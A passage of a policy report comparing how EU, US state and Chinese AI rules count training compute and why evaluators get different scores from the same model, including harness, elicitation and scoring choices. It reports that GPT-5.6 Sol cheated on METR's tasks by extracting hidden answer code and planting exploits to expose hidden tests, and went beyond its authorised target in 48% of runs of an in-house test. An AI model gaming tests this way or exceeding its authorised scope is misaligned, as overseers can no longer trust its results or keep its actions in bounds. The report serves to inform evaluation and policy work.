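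#### Synthetic data

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed them to find the 10. But if a data generation experiment fails and the developer discards all its results, the Commission doesn't count the experiment's compute. It may be hard to tell which rule applies when a developer salvages a small part of a failed batch.

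The EU total excludes compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, since a provider may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text. A developer could therefore lower its EU total by publishing the data it generated. Few developers will want to give competitors that data, but one just above the threshold may prefer doing so to taking on the extra duties.

Erben and colleagues would exclude all reusable synthetic data, public or private. They argue that such data is like a textbook, which a developer could use to train any number of models, and that a company that generates its data should not face a higher count than one that buys it. They concede that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, which left the Commission little room to exclude it. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's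 phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model, though phi-4 is an extreme case. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o for most of the generation. A developer that buys text from another company's model often does not know how many parameters that model has, and would have to guess the number to comply with the EU rule.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, because the model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them. In AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, searching for each practice move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on the move took about 10¹¹, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count the practice games, since they depended on the program's current state and would have been of little use to another program.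 The games also count under the Commission's general principle, and probably under SB 53's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning.

#### Merged and modified models

Developers sometimes build a model from the parameters of several others. If a developer combines ten models, each trained separately with 10²⁵ FLOP, into a mixture of experts, the Commission's rule gives a total of at least 10²⁶ FLOP because it adds up the compute behind all the parameters. The Frontier Model Forum would also add up the compute of all ten if the developer then trained the combination further. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP, because they think combining models mostly pools existing abilities. The difference between these totals is as large as the gap between the EU and US thresholds. Erben and colleagues admit that their method could let a developer hide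 compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

When a developer modifies a model that someone else trained, SB 53 adds the new compute to the old. The total covers the original training run and any significant later changes, including those made through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a start-up takes an open model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it with another 10²². The result is a frontier model because the total exceeds 10²⁶. But the start-up is not a frontier developer, because the law reserves that term for those who themselves use, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. The law's duties fall on frontier developers, so the start-up has none.

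Under the EU's one-third rule, the start-up would become a provider only above 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The original developer can lower the limit for everyone who builds on its model by keeping its compute secret, in this case by a factor of twelve.

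#### New York's original cost test

Before its 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10²⁶ operations and had a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. The cost covered only the final training run, at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began. Using a market price kept a company from lowering the figure with cheap chips of its own, but it made the law's scope depend on cloud rental prices.

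The RAISE Act's duties originally fell on "large developers", defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that the amended law's scope matches California's apart from a few qualifiers, such as a required link to New York and an exemption for academic research. The amendment also dropped New York's rule on distillation.

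### One training run, three totals

Suppose a developer pre-trains a dense model with 2 × 10¹¹ parameters on 4 × 10¹³ tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the formula. Reinforcement learning, including generating the model's attempts, adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A teacher model with 10¹² parameters generated 10¹³ tokens of private synthetic data for the project. Generating text needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so this took another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer had earlier trained the teacher on 3 × 10¹³ tokens, using 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

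| Work | FLOP | EU guidelines | SB 53, if synthetic data is excluded | Everything upstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing the synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **8.8 × 10²⁵** | **6.8 × 10²⁵** | **2.68 × 10²⁶** |

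The largest total is almost four times the smallest, although all the arithmetic is correct. SB 53's total depends on whether generating training data counts as part of training, which the statute does not address. Its list of what the total "shall include" may not be complete, so a court could decide that it does count. Even then, the total would be 8.8 × 10²⁵, still below the 10²⁶ threshold.

The EU's rules for systemic risk cover this model on any of the three totals. The laws of California, New York and Illinois do not cover it unless the teacher's training counts, and their shared definition gives little reason to count it. The student is a new model, not a modification of the teacher, so its developer does not have to publish a transparency report when releasing it. Under SB 53, the developer would not even have to report a disaster caused by the student as a "critical safety incident",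 because each of the four kinds of incident in the definition involves a frontier model, either directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk.

The developer is still a frontier developer, because it trained the teacher, which exceeds 10²⁶ operations on its own. It has to meet the law's requirements for the teacher, including a safety framework if its revenue is above $500 million. If it had bought the synthetic data from another company and had no other model of that size, it would not be a frontier developer, but its EU total would still be 8.8 × 10²⁵.

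New York's original text would have treated the student differently. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation and an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the teacher's training would have cost about $250 million and the student's pre-training about $67 million. The teacher would have met the first definition of a frontier model, and the student would have met the second if its capabilities were similar to the teacher's. A developer that trained both would have spent more than $100 million in total and become a large developer. One that trained only the student, on text bought from the teacher's owner, would have spent too little to qualify, so it would have had no duties under the law even though its model was covered.

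### Distilling a model to stay below a threshold

A company can use distillation to transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one that falls below a threshold. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute.

A company could, at least on paper, stay below 10²⁵ FLOP this way. Training a student with 5 × 10¹⁰ parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the teacher from the previous example generates 10¹² of those tokens and the company keeps them private, the EU total rises by 2 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold. That total excludes the 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the teacher. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on placing a model on the EU market, so they may not apply to a teacher that never leaves the company.

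The Commission can still designate the student model, but has to find it first. Erben and colleagues propose looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. That seems the most promising check on distillation, because it relies on performance, which outsiders can measure.

Whether the count should include the teacher's compute is a harder question. Epoch AI argues that leaving it out underestimates the student, because the teacher's compute largely determines what the student can learn. But one teacher may train many students, and adding its full compute to each would count a single training run many times. A 7-billion-parameter model for phones could then exceed 10²⁶. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would avoid this, but Erben and colleagues point out that nobody has a reliable way to measure how much of a student's ability comes from the teacher.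 New York's original text avoided the problem by putting distilled models in a separate category, with a lower cost limit and no need to add up compute across models. It did not say what counts as "similar or equivalent capabilities", which would probably have led to disputes, but it dealt with distillation more directly than any other approach so far.

Companies have good commercial reasons to distil models, since small ones are faster and cheaper to run. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a larger model, Behemoth. Epoch AI names no developer that has distilled a model to escape a law, but a company that distils only to save money still gets the lower compute count.

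### Counting operations of different precision

Storing numbers with fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. An H100 GPU does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission, the Frontier Model Forum, and Erben and colleagues all count every operation equally, regardless of precision. SB 53 doesn't set different weights for different precisions either.

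The same machines can produce very different totals in the same time, depending on the precision of their arithmetic. A cluster of 20,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation performs about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic and about 1.4 × 10²⁶ in 8-bit. Only the 8-bit run passes the 10²⁶ threshold in the US state laws.

US export controls measure chip performance differently, multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For an H100, that is roughly 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 in 16-bit arithmetic and 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 in 8-bit. The score stays the same because the H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit, but the bit length is half as long.

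The weighted score and the equal count each suit their purpose. Export officials want to know how powerful a chip is, whatever number format the buyer will use, and a weighted score prevents a manufacturer from changing the result by quoting a different format. A training threshold is supposed to indicate what a model can do. Erben and colleagues report that two models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well even if one used 32-bit numbers and the other 16-bit. A weighted total would be twice as high for the 32-bit model despite its marginal gain in performance. Counting operations equally may work less well at very low precision, since some experimental models replace most multiplications with additions of one-bit values. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations the developer actually performed in training these models, but they do not say whether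 a one-bit addition should count as much as a 16-bit multiplication.

The hardware-based formula can also give the wrong total if H is not the peak speed for the numerical format used in training. A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic but entered the 16-bit speed would report half the true total, an error well beyond the Commission's 30% margin. Many training runs mix formats, and a chip's utilisation record does not separate them when two processes share the chip. Erben and colleagues suggest using the speed of the smallest format in such cases, which may overstate the total but will not place a model below the threshold when it belongs above it.

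Faster arithmetic would have had the opposite effect under New York's original cost test. At the prices assumed above, 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million in 16-bit arithmetic and half that in 8-bit. A developer using just over 10²⁶ operations could have switched from 16-bit to 8-bit and brought the cost below $100 million, so that its model no longer met the first definition of a frontier model.

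## Why do two evaluators get different results from the same model?

Once two people agree on a counting rule, their compute totals for the same training run should be close. Test scores are harder to match. An evaluator has to decide what to measure, which tasks to set, which harness to use, how much effort to put into drawing out the model's ability, and how to score the output. The developer usually decides how much access the evaluator gets. Any of these choices can change the result substantially, as several cases published in 2026 show.

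### What the test measures, and on which tasks

Two evaluators may use the same word, such as "safe", for different things. In 2025 a group of government institutes tested how safely AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) dealt with fraud and private data. An agent passed a malicious task only if it refused outright. It failed a harmless task if it refused, and it failed some harmless tasks because it could not use the tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures. An agent that used tools badly could therefore get a lower safety score without doing any harm, and an evaluator who counted only harmful acts would have rated it as safer.

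ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules the model has to discover. Its score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a human player, so a model that finishes every game but takes more actions than a human scores lower than it would if the benchmark only counted completed games.

Evaluators who agree on what to measure can still get different results by running different tasks. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across several programs. The lab's results cover all 108 tasks in the June release. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports scores on the August release, and only on the 82 tasks that run offline. An agent that completes 20 of those 82 tasks and none of the other 26 would score 24.4% on the subset but 18.5% on the full set. *RSIAgent* also gives a score of zero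 to one task whose setup failed, while another evaluator might have excluded it.

Task length has a larger effect. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the OSWorld tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes. An evaluator who saves money by picking short tasks will therefore get a higher score than one who includes long tasks.

### The harness

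*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides the clearest case of a harness changing a score. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra on the same games. The model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same bare interface. The model sees the game, chooses an action and can carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and, when the history grows long, uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

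| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

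With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. At low effort, the gap between the harnesses was 80 points. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting.

OpenAI had already explained the mechanism for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

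OpenAI recommends that evaluators use these settings because they match how people use its models in ChatGPT and Codex. The company benefits from the higher score, but its argument is sound if the goal is to measure what customers will get. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under identical conditions, and a harness built around one company's features is a poor choice for that. The foundation now publishes both scores with labels.

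Readers can still confuse scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The closest figure for Sol with OpenAI's preferred settings is 38.3%. Even that isn't perfectly comparable with Astra's 99.9%, because OpenAI measured it on the public games, while ARC Prize keeps the games behind Astra's score partly private. With the official harness, Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3% versus 7.8%), which suggests that they are easier.

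Smaller changes to a harness can also affect scores. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks when it could take one action per turn and 18.2% when it could send several at once. OSWorld 2.0 also let the Claude models use Anthropic's own tool for operating a computer, while the other models wrote code to move the mouse and press keys. This is a reasonable way to show each model at its best, but the ranking then compares models together with their tools.

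### Effort and access

Capability elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's ability. It includes rewriting prompts, choosing how long the model may reason and deciding how many steps it gets. If evaluators do too little of it, the model looks weaker than it is. But allowing more reasoning or more steps doesn't always raise the score. With the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low reasoning effort than with no reasoning, and the medium run cost almost twice as much as the maximum run while scoring 24 points lower. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 stayed near 14% whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps.

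Elicitation can also inflate a score. If an evaluator adjusts the prompts until the model does well on a set of questions and then reports the score on those same questions, part of the result reflects the tuning. In its July 2026 guide to automated testing, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups: two to five for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. NAAIMES calls failure to separate them one of the most common and consequential mistakes in automated testing. On a test of 100 questions, an evaluator who follows this advice has only 20 to 30 left for the final score, which may therefore be less precise than one based on all 100.

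How much an evaluator can do depends on what the developer provides. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the research organisation METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness. Someone using the public version sees less, and safeguards may block the test. OpenAI says on its launch page for Astra that Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs of a new in-house test. An outsider with ordinary access could not repeat that measurement, because the safeguards would be on.

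Access often comes with conditions. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR (2026) states that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on confidential information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

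Other evaluators have more limited access to models and computing power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and found none with documented access to a proprietary model's internals or to a pre-release version. Several relied on free computing credits that expire, so their teams could publish a sound result once and then be unable to repeat the evaluation on the next model.

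Two evaluators who ask for the same model by name may still get different versions of it. Companies that host models sometimes limit how much text the model can read at once or round its parameters to fewer bits, which saves memory but can weaken performance. NAAIMES suggests checking early results against the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This will catch a badly configured model, but it could also bias the results, because an evaluator who looks for errors only when a score seems too low will tend to report scores closer to the developer's.

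### The scoring rule

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to place on this scale because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests.

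METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with solving a problem it avoided. Counting it as a failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so an evaluator who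 used different wording might have seen less cheating.

Partial credit raises a similar problem without any cheating. OSWorld 2.0 tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The binary score is the percentage of tasks on which the model gets full credit, while the partial score is the average credit over all tasks. A model that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would get a binary score of 0% and a partial score of 96%.

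| Model | Actions per turn | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% |

The ranking of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 depends on the scoring method. GPT-5.5 leads on partial credit, though by too little to mean much, while on the binary score Opus 4.7 finished about six more of the 108 tasks. The binary score is more relevant to a company that wants an agent to work unsupervised. The partial score is probably more informative for someone studying what a model could do with a little human help. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) usefully reports both for its own model, 18.5% binary and 48.4% partial.

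The scoring software also makes mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models reviewed every attempt, and two groups of people checked 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The team judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of cases the agent had done the task, and in another 4.7% the task was impossible as set. One task, for example, asked about the battery of a virtual machine that had no battery.

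The rate of these errors varies by benchmark. Dong and colleagues found wrongly rejected answers in about 22% of the recorded failures on WebArena, which tests web browsing, but in none of the 24 on WorkArena, which covers office software. If an agent officially scores 40% and the average rate of 10.7% applies to its failures, it actually completed about 46% of the tasks. The audit covered only recorded failures, so some recorded successes may also be wrong, which would lower that estimate.

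### The joint tests by national institutes

Government institutes have tested models together to find out how far their methods agree. They have published three joint exercises, and Adan and colleagues had found no later one as of November 2026.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, a pilot on a single model in November 2024. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes) describes it as a proof of concept. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, which was presented in Paris in February 2025 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). It covered cybersecurity and the strength of safeguards in ten languages. These were English and the nine that have chapters in the full report on the language tests,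 *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026): Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

Nine members took part in the third exercise in July 2025: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States did not take part. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private data, and the United Kingdom led the cyberattack tests. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

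For the fraud and privacy tests, the institutes took most of their tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on phishing and impersonation. They translated the resulting 156 tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The agents used simulated tools. The report doesn't name the models. Model A, a large model with private parameters, behaved safely in 33–57% of tasks depending on the language, averaging about 46%. Model B, a smaller model with public parameters, did so in 14–35%, averaging about 23%.

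Two further models judged the same behaviour alongside human annotators. One disagreed with the annotators in 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Sometimes an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The annotators marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some of the judge models passed it because the agent had not finished. The judge models were usually more lenient than the annotators, but for Mandarin both were stricter. An evaluator who relied on a judge model would therefore have reported different safety rates, with the size and direction of the error depending on the language.

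The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that no Indian institute belonged to the network that tested Telugu and Hindi, and that Kenya scored its own tasks with tools designed elsewhere. Indian and Kenyan institutes were the best placed to notice errors in those languages, but they had the least control over the tools.

Human annotators also disagreed about whether it is acceptable to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some were more willing than others to mark a doubtful case as impossible to assess. With 156 tasks, a difference in three judgements is enough to move a score by about two percentage points.

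France and South Korea changed parts of the method. In the main test, the judge model had to work out whether a task was malicious before scoring it, although the institutes already knew the answer. France wrote a prompt that skipped this step and tried it on a different model. South Korea varied temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant difference across five runs at each level. It also found that larger models generally behaved more safely than smaller ones from the same family, except for one large model in the fraud tests. According to the report, the judge may have mislabelled some of that model's failures.

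The exercises provide limited evidence about how closely institutes' results agree. Singapore ran the main fraud and privacy tests for everyone on its own software, while the other institutes mostly translated tasks and annotated the output. Using the same harness was sensible for comparing languages, but the exercises didn't test how much results would differ if each of the nine institutes built its own test, as they normally do. The main results also come from a single run for each model and language, and outsiders can't repeat the runs because the models are anonymous.

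### What the network agreed in 2026

The network behind these exercises is now called NAAIMES, and AISI, the British institute, coordinates it this year. In February 2026 the network published eight points of consensus from a meeting in San Diego, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Members agree that evaluators should state their purpose before they start and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Evaluators should also check their results for errors, give estimates of uncertainty, consider different languages and cultures, and report each evaluation separately, with headline findings that a non-specialist can follow.

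Finally, on elicitation, members agreed that an evaluator may aim for a model's best possible performance or for its performance in ordinary use, depending on the purpose. On this view, both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores could reflect good practice. Two evaluators who follow the consensus have to say which kind of result they are reporting, but they can still publish very different numbers.

The July guide is more specific about comparisons. It recommends always scoring every model with the same criteria and graders, but the prompt can vary depending on the question. Evaluators who want to know whether one prompt suits several models should keep it fixed, whereas those who want to know what each model can do may need a different prompt for each. The guide also recommends validating automated judges against human judgements on a sample, which the discrepancies in the third joint exercise justify.

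However, the guide covers only existing automated tests, not the design of new tests or the interpretation of results. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful. It also excludes tests of agents, though it says many of its practices apply to them. ARC-AGI-3, METR's tasks and OSWorld 2.0 all test agents, so the guide does not settle the largest disagreements described above.

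In February the members also listed open questions. They had not agreed on whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm, or on what an evaluator with little money should do first. They were unsure how flexible report templates should be, how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it, and how much to publish, since a detailed method can also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

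Individual members have since published their own answers to some of these questions, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The French institute would start by asking which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute favours openness about aims and methods but would withhold sensitive material such as test data on biological weapons. If evaluators withhold test data, others cannot fully repeat their work, so the network will have to decide how much repeatability to give up. The network plans to turn to agents next.

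### What Europe, California and China ask a test to show

Regulators differ first in what they require evaluators to measure. The EU's code of practice addresses systemic risk, and its signatories must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Evaluators are supposed to draw out as much of a model's ability as a realistic attacker could. Each provider defines the level of risk it considers acceptable, since the code sets no universal pass mark, and must justify that level to the AI Office.

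California's SB 53 gives developers more freedom. Each large developer chooses its own tests for catastrophic risk and describes them in its framework. One company could test whether a model helps trained biologists in a laboratory, while another relies on written questions about biology. Both could comply, but the first company's result would be much better evidence of the real danger. The law lets readers see such differences if the frameworks are detailed enough, but does not remove them.

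China is the only one of the three to set numerical pass marks. Its national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and mainly covers what a service says to the public. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination and violations of privacy. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. When assessors draw 1,000 questions at random, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and at least 500 legitimate questions. The service must refuse at least 95% of the first set but no more than 5% of the second, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

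Evaluators can learn almost nothing about systemic risk in the European sense from a pass under the Chinese standard. The Chinese test is run on the finished service with its filters on. A service could block nearly every forbidden question and still run on a model that gives expert help with a cyberattack once someone removes the filters. The pass mark also reflects a different kind of harm. It allows up to 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks but would be far too many for working instructions to make a nerve agent.

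A small model with no dangerous abilities would not worry the AI Office or a Californian developer's safety team, but it could fail an evaluation in China by answering political questions freely. A developer cannot fix this by rescoring old results, because the European evaluation did not include those questions.

Results may diverge within the European system too. The code calls for signatories to use independent external evaluators in many cases, and the Commission has acknowledged that these evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. Two providers could submit external evaluations of the same risk that differ in harness, effort and scoring. The code requires evaluations to be reproducible, so the AI Office should at least be able to ask for the settings and have someone run one provider's test on the other's model.

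## What do parallel AI standards cost, and what do they protect?

A developer that already complies with one AI regime pays for a second only where it cannot reuse its work. The safety framework it wrote for California will probably satisfy New York's law too, so that law adds little cost. China's question bank for chatbots has almost nothing in common with a European evaluation of cyberattack skills, so a company that wants to sell in both markets pays for both tests in full.

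### What a second regime adds

Before a company can comply with a rule, it has to find out whether the rule applies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's philanthropic arm, describes firms that do not know which frameworks to follow or which auditors to hire. METR's comparison of frontier AI rules (2026) saves developers some reading, but their lawyers still have to apply each definition to the developers' models.

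Each regime also requires its own records. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that developers generally have to keep compliance documents for the life of a model plus five years, while the EU requires ten. Storing files for longer costs little, but logging the work in enough detail for every compute-counting rule takes more effort.

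Reporting deadlines create similar work. Suppose a developer loses control of a model and someone dies as a result. The EU's code of practice allows 10 days to report a death, New York 72 hours, and California 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life. A company that reports within a day meets all of these deadlines, but its lawyers must still check each definition of an incident and send separate reports while its engineers deal with the emergency.

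Delaying a model's release could cost a developer far more than paperwork. If the model would add $1 billion a year in revenue, each week of delay postpones about $19 million. But the EU and the three US states do not require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model, so the delay comes mainly from the developer's own testing. It is hard to say how much of that testing a careful company would have done anyway.

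Legal uncertainty can also delay a release. *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), a Völkerrechtsblog post by a law student, argues that companies may rationally postpone a product because they cannot predict what a failure would cost them in court. The argument is plausible, but the post gives no example of a delayed model. Companies can also spend money on rules that are later abandoned, as the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule was when the president revoked the order behind it.

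### What the estimates cover

The main published estimates give the cost of a single rule or a whole class of laws. None gives the added cost of a second regime for a developer that already complies with a first.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) comes closest to estimating the cost of frontier rules. The organisation, which was arguing for stricter rules, estimated that complying with the European Parliament's draft article on general-purpose models would cost about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP: €644,000 for internal evaluations, €410,000 for external ones, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. That is 0.07% of the roughly €2 billion it expected such a model to cost. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the share rose to 1.34%.

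These are rough estimates for a draft that changed before it became law. The Future Society based the price of external evaluations partly on other regulated industries, because no mature market for such evaluations existed. Its figure for internal evaluations covers only the salaries of a team of five working for 3 to 5.5 months and omits the cost of running the model.

By this estimate, if a second regime accepted the internal evaluations but required a new external evaluation and its own paperwork, it would add about €770,000 for the largest model, or 0.04% of the investment. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be less than half a percent. This supports the claim in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that compliance would be a small fraction of what frontier models cost to develop.

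The US Commerce Department gave an even smaller estimate for its proposed reporting rule, 5,000 hours a year for the whole industry. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) divides these hours among 15 companies, the most the department thought would qualify, and gets 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the rate California's economists used for lawyers in a separate study, that comes to about $33,500 per company.

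Three industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also cites the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who expected each company to pay $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Her range equals 5,000 hours at $114 to $163 an hour, so she may have applied the whole industry's hours to one company. Rinehart asked three chatbots to estimate the first-year burden and got answers ranging from 280 to 1,140 hours, which he treats as a rough check. Official estimates of this kind have a poor record. According to Rinehart, federal auditors who reviewed 200 of them in 2018 found one up to $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

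The debate over state laws involves much larger estimates. The trade group CCIA claims that overriding state AI regulation would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue from the economic growth CCIA expects AI to bring without the state rules. The estimate compares state regulation with no state regulation, so it cannot show how much of the cost comes from having several rules instead of one.

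Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a projection that Colorado's original AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030. Colorado replaced that law before it took effect. The law dealt with discrimination by algorithms, so neither figure is evidence about compute reporting or frontier evaluations.

Some of these costs may fall as AI improves. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future systems to carry out many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. Matching one report to another regime's template looks like an early candidate for automation. Automation would help less with the cost of running a test or with a statute whose meaning no court has settled.

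### The price of running a test

An evaluator has to pay to run the model as well as for staff. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on three benchmarks covering science questions, competition mathematics and software repair. They multiplied the number of tokens each model read and wrote by the lowest listed price between April 2024 and November 2025. For models that set a new record, the cost of a run rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. Over the same period, the cost of reaching any fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

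Both trends can hold at once because the best models now reason at much greater length. In the paper's example, if the price of computation falls tenfold but a slight improvement takes a hundred times more of it, the total bill rises tenfold. The data cover only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and they leave budget planners with a wide range. A test that costs $1,000 would cost $9,000 after two years at the lower rate and $324,000 at the higher one.

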